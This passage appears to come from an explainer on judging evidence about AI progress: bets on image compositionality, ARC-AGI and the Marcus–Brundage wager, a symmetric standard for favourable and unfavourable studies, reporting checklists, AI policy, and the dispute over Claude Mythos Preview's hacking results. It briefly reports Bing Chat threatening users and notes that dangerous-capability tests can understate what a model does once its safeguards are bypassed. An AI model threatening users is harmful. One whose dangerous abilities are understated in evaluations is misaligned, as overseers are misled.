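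Vitor also objected to how Alexander had handled the bet. Alexander had announced the 2022 win without asking him, and Vitor woke up to hundreds of comments discussing the bet as if it were over. He said that he had never agreed to let robots stand in for people, and that Alexander had apologised to various famous people but not to him. However, *Edwin Chen*, a page in an unofficial index to the blog, quotes a retraction from the time that includes "Sorry to Vitor and others".

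In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted that he had behaved badly and apologised. The terms named a judge for disagreements but didn't require either party to consult the other before announcing a result. A rule against declaring victory until both parties agreed or the judge ruled would have prevented most of the trouble.

### Marcus's objection

The day after Alexander's final announcement, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. His argument has three premises of unequal strength.

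**Companies can train on known prompts.** The five prompts had been public for three years, so a model might have learned those scenes without getting better at others. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader worried about contamination suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the picture convincing. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. These tests were informal, but training on the five known prompts would not explain their results, so contamination probably wasn't the main reason for the success.

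Success on some prompts is not mastery, and Marcus had made much the same point in June 2022, long before the result. The bet's terms concerned five scenes, but Alexander's announcement began by describing it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality".

Alexander replied that he had acknowledged remaining problems in his announcement. He had asked GPT-4o to draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper, and with a raven on its shoulder carrying a key, and it got some details wrong. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome the problem when they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue. This hypothesis is reasonable, but by offering it he also conceded that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality.

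**New counterexamples were easy to find.** Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and argued that finding them would be much harder if AI had reached human-level general intelligence.

These failures are good evidence against mastery, but they don't show how often GPT-4o fails, because Marcus doesn't say how many prompts he tried. Complicated prompts also give a model more chances to go wrong. A model that gets each of five strange details right 70% of the time will get all five right in only 17% of images, and four images in a row will all contain mistakes almost half the time.

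*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) measures progress better because it uses a fixed list of prompts. Ernest Davis, who has often written with Marcus, repeated 17 prompts he had tried in November 2024. He gave ChatGPT three chances at each and explained its mistakes after each failure. In 2024 it had failed on 11 of them. In July 2025 it failed on only four of those 11, and on one new prompt. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears, but when Davis asked for an airplane with eagle's wings in place of its own, it kept the ordinary wings too.

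### What the bet settled

The bet's outcome showed that an AI system could draw all five scenes by June 2025, so Vitor's forecast was wrong. DALL-E 2's failures on these prompts were therefore not a permanent limit of AI image generation.

The bet did not settle whether larger models and more data are enough to solve compositionality, because its terms allowed any method. In 2022 Alexander had presented Imagen's results as some evidence that they were enough. Some of the blog's readers thought that GPT-4o had improved because it handled text and images in a more integrated way, which would be a change of design as well as scale.

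The bet also did not settle what "real understanding" is. Alexander thinks it is pattern matching at a deep enough level, while Vitor had argued that understanding requires an internal model of the world. They never agreed on a picture that a system could draw only if one of them was right, so Vitor could concede the bet and still believe, as he does, that AI is far from truly solving the problem.

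### How newer image models do

Newer models can draw some of the best-known counterexamples. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that some image generators could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026 Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

AI systems still have trouble with other simple requests. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asks each new image generator for a spider with its left front leg missing. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest of those he had tried, because it left out a leg, but it was the wrong leg. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reported in August that AI systems still label pictures incorrectly.

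In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested more than 20 image models on 801 prompts they had designed to be as hard as possible. One prompt is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. The table gives the strict score, which is the percentage of images that meet every hard requirement, for four generations of OpenAI's image models, starting with the one that generated GPT-4o's pictures. Counterfactual prompts describe something that goes against common sense, such as a football team celebrating that it came last.

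| Model | All prompts | Counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 overall, the highest of the dedicated image models. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 by writing code that draws the picture, although its pictures were less attractive.

These scores are little guide to how the models handle ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues also didn't test people, many of whom would struggle to arrange 23 dice correctly. On a broader test reported in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), GPT-Image-1 scored 84.1 out of 100 for drawing several objects, 75.9 for giving them the right attributes and 72.7 for relating them correctly. The same model can therefore seem competent or hopeless depending on who chose the prompts. The rise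 in scores across the four generations is more informative, because all four were tested on the same prompts.

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 saw them, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that required a hidden calculation, such as the one about dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The image model could often draw the scene once another model had worked out what should be in it. But on prompts about perspective and three-dimensional shapes, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

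### Moving the goalposts

*Moving the goalposts* means changing a criterion after seeing a result, to avoid accepting what the result shows. Sceptics do it by demanding something harder after a success, and optimists do it by accepting something easier after a failure, as Alexander did when he excused the robot that didn't look like a farmer.

But people sometimes have good reason to change a test, because it may turn out to measure less than they thought. Two questions help to distinguish a fair revision from an excuse:

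1. Did the old criterion stand for something that the success failed to deliver?
2. Did the person state the new criterion before knowing its result?

A revision is fair if the answer to both questions is yes. If only the first answer is yes, the complaint about the old test may be right, but the new result is weak evidence because the person could have picked it from many results.

Marcus's objection to the bet is strong on the first question, because the prompts were meant to test a general ability to combine parts and GPT-4o still failed at similar tasks. On the second question, he had explained in 2022 why particular prompts would not be enough, but he chose his new counterexamples by looking for prompts that GPT-4o failed.

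He also predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He stated this criterion in advance, but it is vague. It doesn't limit how long the search may take or how complicated the prompts may be, and a determined person could probably find some failure in any system or human artist.

A later case is less favourable to Marcus. One of his standard tests was to ask for a bicycle with its parts labelled. His *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* reports that a newer model drew an impressive diagram with several wrong labels. He then asked for an unusually tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and found more mistakes. He had a good reason to change the prompt, because the web is full of labelled bicycles that a model could imitate. But he published the new prompt together with its result. The test was meant to show whether AI understands everyday objects, yet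 the new version required a bicycle expert's knowledge, and Marcus concedes that the average person would fail it too.

#### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet started ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. Two months later, Marcus cited the poor results on that version as further evidence that AI had not mastered compositionality. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

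By then there was a third version, in which the solver has to explore small game-like environments and discover how they work. In the second version, the solver studies a few examples of coloured grids and works out the rule that connects them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve every environment in the third version and that the best models scored under 1%.

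Suppose a sceptic said in 2025 that AI could not cope with unfamiliar problems, and named ARC-AGI-2 as the test. Switching to ARC-AGI-3 would be consistent with that claim, because exploring an unfamiliar environment is part of coping with unfamiliar problems and the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 didn't test it. Whether the switch was fair also depends on when the sceptic made it. Adopting the new test in March 2026 was a real risk, because nobody knew how quickly later models would improve on it. However, the low scores at its launch were already known, so they could not count as a successful prediction.

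The result went against the sceptic. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the third version with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A sceptic who now calls for a fourth version should first say what success on the third failed to deliver.

The two scores also show why a criterion has to fix the settings. A forecast that no AI would exceed 90% on the third version in 2026 would be wrong if the adapted setup counted. If only the standard setup counted, the forecast would still have been right in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapted setup is the better test of whether any system can do the task, while the standard one allows a fairer comparison between models. Someone who waited for the scores before choosing a setup could pick the one that helped their case.

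### The Marcus and Brundage bet

A larger bet is still open. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide them by the kind of person who could do them:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
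- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most capable people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, so he needs at least two of the four hardest even if AI manages all the others. If he wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If he loses, he donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. He would need a better than 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. An early forecast on Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, put his chance of winning at 17%.

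The terms cover several things that Alexander and Vitor left open. Marcus and Brundage would both treat eight successes as strong evidence of artificial general intelligence. They rule out using ten completely separate systems, and they suggest limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. After experts raised concerns about the mathematical task, they clarified that the AI must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and that the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or easy to add to them.

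In December 2026 the bet has about 13 months left, and the evidence so far is mixed. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help produce an enormous computer-checked proof, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture may have made a discovery that meets the required standard, if the judges decide that mathematics counts.

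The programming task requires reliability, which is harder to show. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. AI agents had also written programs as large as a web browser, but imperfectly, and the bet requires code without bugs.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. The November scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest otherwise, although the benchmark's small environments are much simpler than most commercial video games.

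According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The terms call for a ruling only on what AI can do by the end of 2027, so the judges won't have to decide whether this prediction was right.

The judges have broad discretion, which they will need because the bet's terms don't define "Pulitzer-caliber" or "Oscar-caliber". They can count invented legal cases or failed proofs, but unless Marcus and Brundage agree on definitions first, the judges will have to decide what those phrases mean after reading the books and screenplays.

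## Applying the same standard to favourable and unfavourable evidence

Most claims about AI reach readers after the result is out, when it is too late to set a criterion in advance. Readers can still judge these claims fairly by applying the *symmetric standard*, which means asking whether the study would persuade them if exactly the same method had produced the opposite result.

Suppose researchers give one cheap model 20 legal questions and it gets 18 wrong. A reader who takes this as proof that AI can't do legal work should imagine that the model got 18 right. If the reader would then object that 20 questions are too few, or that one model can't represent all of AI, the same objections apply to the actual result.

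Some flaws tend to push a result in one direction. Leaked answers can raise a score but seldom lower it, while bad prompts usually lower it. Applying the same standard to a success and a failure therefore means looking equally hard for flaws that could have produced each result, even if the objections differ.

Probability theory has a related rule. What a reader believes before a test has to equal the average of what they expect to believe afterwards:

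P(claim) = P(pass) × P(claim, given a pass) + P(fail) × P(claim, given a fail)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. The reader also thinks that a model with the ability would pass a test 60% of the time, and a model without it 20% of the time. The chance of a pass is then 40%. A pass should raise the reader's estimate to 75%, and a fail should lower it to 33%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%, which equals the original 50%.

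A reader who would accept a fail but explain away a pass can predict, before anyone runs the test, that their estimate will fall to 40% on average (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 33%). The two results can move the estimate by different amounts, here 25 points for a pass and 17 for a fail. But if one result would move it, the other has to move it in the opposite direction.

Scott Alexander named the usual breach of this standard in his 2014 essay *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor*. He imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, using the idea to take other people's cattle. Heraclitus argues that a cow changes from day to day, so today's cow can't be the one its owner bought. The argument may be hard to answer, but he never applies it to his own property.

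People apply a double standard to evidence about AI when they say that no benchmark can measure reasoning, then cite a low benchmark score to show that models can't reason. If the benchmark doesn't measure reasoning, a low score is no more informative than a high one.

### How people judge unwelcome studies

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) provides the best-known evidence that people judge studies by their results. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers invented both studies and varied which method went with which conclusion.

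*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online. The table gives their average ratings of how well each study was done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Who judged | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
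| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each group thought the study that supported its view was better. Since the methods were the same on average, the participants must have been judging the studies by their conclusions.

The 1979 experiment is also famous for finding that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty by 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favourable by 1.7. The evidence for this second finding is much weaker, because the students estimated their own change of mind and there was no control group. Guess and Coppock report that no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after seeing the evidence has found this effect.

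They also gave other participants random combinations of studies. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. People with extreme views also showed no sign of moving away from the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, similarly concluded that real polarisation is infrequent. So people can rate a study lower because they dislike its result and still learn from it.

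The usual explanation for the biased ratings, which Edwards (1996) traces to the 1979 paper, is that people accept welcome arguments at face value and search unwelcome ones for faults. Almost every study has faults, so a reader who looks for them only in unwelcome studies will find them only there. The 1979 data fit this explanation, because both groups of students moved towards whatever each study found when they had read only the results, and diverged after reading about the methods and the criticisms. The online repeat didn't clearly reproduce this pattern, because its participants had already diverged after reading the results alone.

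#### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy worded almost exactly like the symmetric standard. In one experiment, people again judged mixed evidence about the death penalty. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In the other experiment, people chose questions to learn about someone's personality, a task in which most people look for answers that confirm their first guess.

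In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. A likely reason is that biased readers already think they are being fair, so being asked to be fair gives them nothing new to do, while imagining the reversed result gives them a specific task. The experiments involved 150 people, and neither was about AI. The participants also had an experimenter to prompt them, and someone reading a headline doesn't.

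### Rules for reporting results

Readers can only apply the standard if they know how the test was done. Several proposals would make researchers and companies tell them.

#### Bowman's rule for failures

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current system for that task
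3. whether the testers set out to trick that model or one like it.

He said his rule was inspired by the Bender Rule, which asks language researchers to state which language they studied. Under his rule, Linzen's 2020 paper would have had to mention that Jia and Liang tested much weaker systems and deliberately tried to mislead them.

The rule covers only failures, and Bowman explains in a footnote that this is deliberate. Developers try to keep a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures, so reports of failure go out of date sooner.

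This is a good reason for the second part of the rule to be one-sided, although there are exceptions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got significantly worse at MRCR, a test of finding information in long texts full of distractions. The reason doesn't extend to the other two parts, because people reading about a success also need to know which system succeeded and whether someone picked the task because the system could do it. Bowman accepts that a matching rule for successes could be helpful.

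Following his rule takes a sentence or two, but researchers do not seem to have adopted it widely. Four years after he published it, the Frontier Lag audit found that about half of abstracts still contained conclusions about AI in general.

#### VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor designed their 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for both successes and failures. Medicine already has reporting standards for trials of AI and for models that predict illness. VERSIO-AI covers a more common kind of study that those standards leave out, in which researchers try an existing language model on a practical task.

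| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| The model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of testing |
| The comparison | Why they chose that model from its family; whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier of model; what they compared it with |
| The settings | Reasoning mode; reasoning effort; tools; scaffold; prompts |
| The evaluation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

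At a minimum, a paper should state the exact model version, the scope of its claim and, where the model has one, the reasoning mode. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini and presented the result as a finding about frontier models would fail on scope, but it would pass if it claimed only to describe a model in ordinary use. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that stating these three items would take about 500 characters, and they want journals to reject without review any paper that omits one of them.

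VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. Gringras and Salahshoor opened it to 60 days of public comment, and they name no journal that requires it. They also need to reconcile two versions of the minimum, because the separate specification asks for the model version and the test date instead. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028 but acknowledge that showing whether the checklist caused any improvement would take a different study.

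The checklist can show that researchers used a weak model with no tools, but not what a better test would have found. Filling it in also doesn't help researchers afford a frontier model, so Gringras and Salahshoor also ask funders to pay for access.

#### STREAM

AI companies publish their own test results, often in long reports that accompany a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for the parts of these reports that cover dangerous capabilities, starting with question-and-answer tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

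A company wants its model to score high in mathematics, but a low score on a weapons test makes the model look safe to release, so the company's report may understate what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note, for example, that some companies have tested only models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypasses them.

STREAM asks a company to report, among other things:

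- what result would show that the model has the dangerous ability, and what result would rule it out
- which version it tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to draw out the ability
- how many runs it did and how uncertain the score is
- how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would make no sense
- what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote this down beforehand
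- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

If publishing every detail could help someone misuse the model, STREAM lets the company show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

STREAM grades only the report of a test, so a company could score well by describing a weak test perfectly, though readers would then be able to see that the test was weak. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to make the standard easy to use, but it is unclear how many companies follow it.

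#### Publishing negative results

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend that AI researchers publish negative results and *preregister* their studies, which means publicly recording their predictions and methods before they start. They argue that researchers rarely publish negative results because journals tend to reject them, other people seldom cite them and funders prefer good news. They say this is common in AI but do not count how often it happens.

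This complaint is compatible with Bowman's that researchers make too much of failures, because the two are about different kinds of failure. Researchers often drop a new method when it doesn't work, which makes AI research look more successful than it is, whereas a surprising failure in a well-known model makes an interesting paper. The missing results are mostly dull ones, either new methods that didn't help or known models that did about as well as expected.

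Preregistration would deal with both problems if journals accepted studies before seeing their results. So far the efforts have been small. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, and an annual challenge to reproduce published results has run since 2018. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, the main venues don't require preregistration. Outside academia, the database of attempts on Erdős problems serves a similar purpose by recording failures as well as successes.

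### Objections to a single standard

One objection is that a rule treating successes and failures alike would be a mistake, because a single success can prove an existence claim but no failure can disprove it.

Applying the same standard to favourable and unfavourable evidence requires keeping the claim fixed. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task at all, whichever answer the reader was hoping for. If the claim is that a model answers 90% of tax questions correctly, right and wrong answers both count, and a reader who wants 500 questions before believing a score of 95% should want about as many before believing a score of 60%. People apply the standard unevenly when they switch claims to suit the result, treating a success as proof of reliability or a failure as proof of a permanent limit.

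#### Unequal money and reach

AI companies can spend far more on publicity than their critics, and they control much of the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the cause. On this view, fairness requires more suspicion of companies.

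A reader should ask what any source would have published if the result had gone the other way. If a company would have kept quiet about a failure, its announcement of a success is weaker evidence of the success rate. The same question applies to a critic who posts one blunder, or to a start-up criticising a model that competes with its own product. A report that hurts its source's interests deserves more weight than usual.

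A claim's reach matters when deciding what to check first. A fact-checker with one free afternoon should probably spend it on a claim that ten million people have seen, but must hold that claim to the same standard as an obscure one.

#### Surprising claims

If extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, as many people hold, then a reader who has good reason to think AI can't do something is entitled to be stricter with a study that reports success. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even the polarisation in the death penalty experiment is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

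This is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI can do a task. Suppose also that 80% of studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other 20% are flawed and report success half the time, whether or not AI can do the task.

| | Before the study | If it reports success | If it reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound | 80% | 44% | 88% |
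| Chance that AI can do the task | 10% | 50% | 1% |

The reader's trust in the study should fall by nearly half if it reports success and rise slightly if it reports failure, even though the method is the same. Rating a study partly by its result is therefore not always bias, and a symmetric standard strict enough to forbid it would be wrong.

The same calculation also limits how sceptical the reader should be. The reader now thinks the study is more likely flawed than sound, but their estimate of the chance that AI can do the task has still risen from 10% to 50%. Someone who stays at 10% because the study is probably flawed has counted their original doubt twice.

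The starting estimate also needs to be reasonable. A 10% estimate that made sense in 2024 may be much too low for a task similar to several that AI has since mastered. Readers can write their estimate down before they look at the study, which keeps them from lowering it after they see the result.

#### Unequal costs

People who worry about dangerous AI often argue that understating what AI can do is worse than overstating it, because people don't prepare for a danger that experts have played down. People who worry about careless use of AI say the opposite, because someone may trust a system that isn't good enough. Each group can conclude that it should demand less evidence for the claims it thinks would be most harmful to ignore.

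Both may be right about the consequences. But consequences don't change how likely a claim is to be true, so they belong in the decision about what to do.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a certain danger is real. Ignoring everything else, the precaution is worth taking when

probability of the danger × L > C, or probability of the danger > C ÷ L.

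If a company would lose $10 million by delaying a model, and the delay would prevent $200 million of harm if the model is dangerous, the company should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. At a 10% chance, it should delay even though the model is probably safe.

A hospital that wants to let a model read scans unsupervised faces the reverse situation. If a reliable model would save it $1 million and an unreliable one would cost it $20 million, it should go ahead only if the chance that the model is reliable is above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. The company and the hospital can apply the same standard of evidence and still act at very different levels of confidence.

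Keeping the two apart also keeps people honest, because someone who thinks a 10% risk justifies a precaution can say so without claiming that the danger is certain. Bowman's warning about strategic underclaiming applies to overclaiming too, since people who exaggerate to get others to act lose credibility when the truth comes out.

#### Evidence-based AI policy

The distinction matters in arguments about regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers should adopt highly committal policies only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard.

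Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

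They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most capable models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the measures fully in place. The United Kingdom had one, its government AI institute.

Process rules have a low C in the formula, so they need little confidence that a danger is real. This argument is persuasive if C really is low. Casper and colleagues call the drawback of registration, some unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible", but they don't measure it, and 15 requirements together would be a greater burden than one. The 17 researchers may not disagree much, since they demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and registering a model is not a highly committal step.

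Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more evidence about smoking. People ask for more evidence both when they want to delay and when the evidence is thin, so the similarity between the statements does little to show which is happening. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them are false.

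Some sceptics rightly reply that money spent on uncertain dangers could instead go to causes with proven benefits, such as global health. But a well-measured benefit isn't always larger. An investment that reliably returns 1% to 2% can be worse on average than one that returns anything from 0% to 10%. Uncertain estimates do need a discount, because someone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest has probably picked one that is too high. Similarly, if the same model is submitted to a leaderboard many times, its best score overstates how good it is. The size of the discount should depend on the case.

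### Whether to demand peer review

Some sceptics of rapid AI progress advise people outside the field to stick to peer-reviewed papers, because reviewers remove the worst work, which a layperson can't easily spot. This advice would exclude company reports, preprints and blog posts, which provide much of the evidence for rapid progress.

The rule would also exclude most evidence about current models, because of the long publication lag that Gabashvili measured. While AI is improving, this makes AI look weaker than it is, even though the rule sounds neutral.

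Peer review also doesn't guarantee that a result will hold up when the study is repeated. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that repeated 100 peer-reviewed studies from three prestigious psychology journals. Only 36% again gave a significant result in the same direction. Another project tried to repeat 193 experiments from important peer-reviewed cancer papers. It managed to repeat 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than the originals.

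One sceptic who had criticised forecasts of imminent human-level AI for lacking evidence later softened the demand, writing that review before publication was not always necessary but that a result should withstand wider scrutiny and replication. This is a better rule because it depends on whether anyone has tried to find the errors rather than on where the work appeared. Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof within a day because Alpöge had released the code. A company's claim about a model that nobody else can use may go unchecked for months, and readers should be less confident in it until someone has checked it.

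Any standard of evidence has to apply to critics too. The same sceptic dismissed the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, partly because it had no academic consensus behind it. When someone pointed out that the criticisms of the model had none either, the sceptic agreed. The criticisms may still be correct, but readers can check the reasoning in both the criticisms and the model.

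### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The dispute that followed is a good test of the symmetric standard because few outsiders could use the model and both sides had to rely on other people's evidence.

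Finding a flaw in a program is different from *exploiting* it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw to do harm. In one of Anthropic's most quoted results, from a test based on the web browser Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working attacks about 1% of the time, and Mythos did so 72% of the time.

#### What the critic said

One critic of AI hype accused commentators of repeating Anthropic's figures as facts rather than advertising. The critic pointed out that the test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some important defences. Mythos nearly always relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

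Given these details, the test did not show that Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser 72% of the time. The details do less to weaken the comparison between the models. If Opus 4.6 faced the same two flaws with the same defences missing and almost never exploited them, Mythos was much better at exploiting them. The critic gave no Opus 4.6 figure to compare with Mythos's 4.4% on the harder version, so we can't tell how much of that advantage remained there.

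The critic also doubted Anthropic's motives. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it might have been building excitement about a model that was not ready for release. A reader replied that companies do not usually advertise a product by calling it dangerous or by publishing mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find, as Anthropic had done.

Later events don't settle this. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. One would expect this whether Anthropic had spent two months making a dangerous model safe or finishing an incomplete one. The reply about advertising has some force, but a warning about danger can also impress investors. In any case, motive affects how carefully to check the figures, and the details of the Firefox test came from Anthropic's own report.

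#### What the replies said

The most telling reply concerned a piece of evidence that the critic had used against Anthropic. An "independent analysis", the critic wrote, had found many of the same flaws with much smaller models that anyone can download. The reader who replied made three objections:

- The analysis came from AISLE, a security company whose business, the reader said, depends on the software around a model mattering more than the model.
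- AISLE had shown the models selected pieces of code that contained the flaws, so the models had not had to search for them.
- AISLE gave no rate of false alarms.

The missing false-positive rate is a serious gap, because a model that flags every function would find every flaw and still be useless. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them contains a flaw. A model that flags the faulty function and 30% of the sound ones finds the flaw but also raises about 300 false alarms, which its users would have to check to find the one real problem.

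If Anthropic had shown Mythos only the faulty code, announced that Mythos had found the flaws and left out the false alarms, the critic would surely, and rightly, have called that misleading. Yet the critic examined Anthropic's test in detail and accepted AISLE's at face value, which is the pattern that Lord, Ross and Lepper described.

This inconsistency does not weaken what the critic said about Firefox, because the missing defences would matter whoever had noticed them. Similarly, AISLE's commercial interest does not refute its analysis, just as Anthropic's does not refute the 72% figure.

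The reader also complained that the critic never said what evidence would be convincing. The critic had argued that language models have fundamental limits, and the reader replied that prominent researchers had confidently made such arguments for years without a great track record. That record is a reason to start out more doubtful of the next such argument, but, as the reader acknowledged, the argument itself still has to be examined.

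#### What Epoch AI found

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear evidence of a practical gain in finding them.

The review supports Anthropic's claim of a leap on exploits and puts its size at seven months. That is a large gain for a single model, but other models could be expected to reach the same level within the year if the earlier trend continued. The critic's doubts about finding flaws had not been answered, so the size of any gain there is unknown. Those doubts do not show that there was no gain, and AISLE's analysis could not show that either without a rate of false alarms.

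Anthropic's decision to restrict the model may have been sensible even if the hacking claims were overstated. It had to decide in April, before Epoch AI's review, and a modest chance that the model would help criminals break into widely used software could have justified a two-month delay. The decision is therefore only weak evidence that the claims were true.
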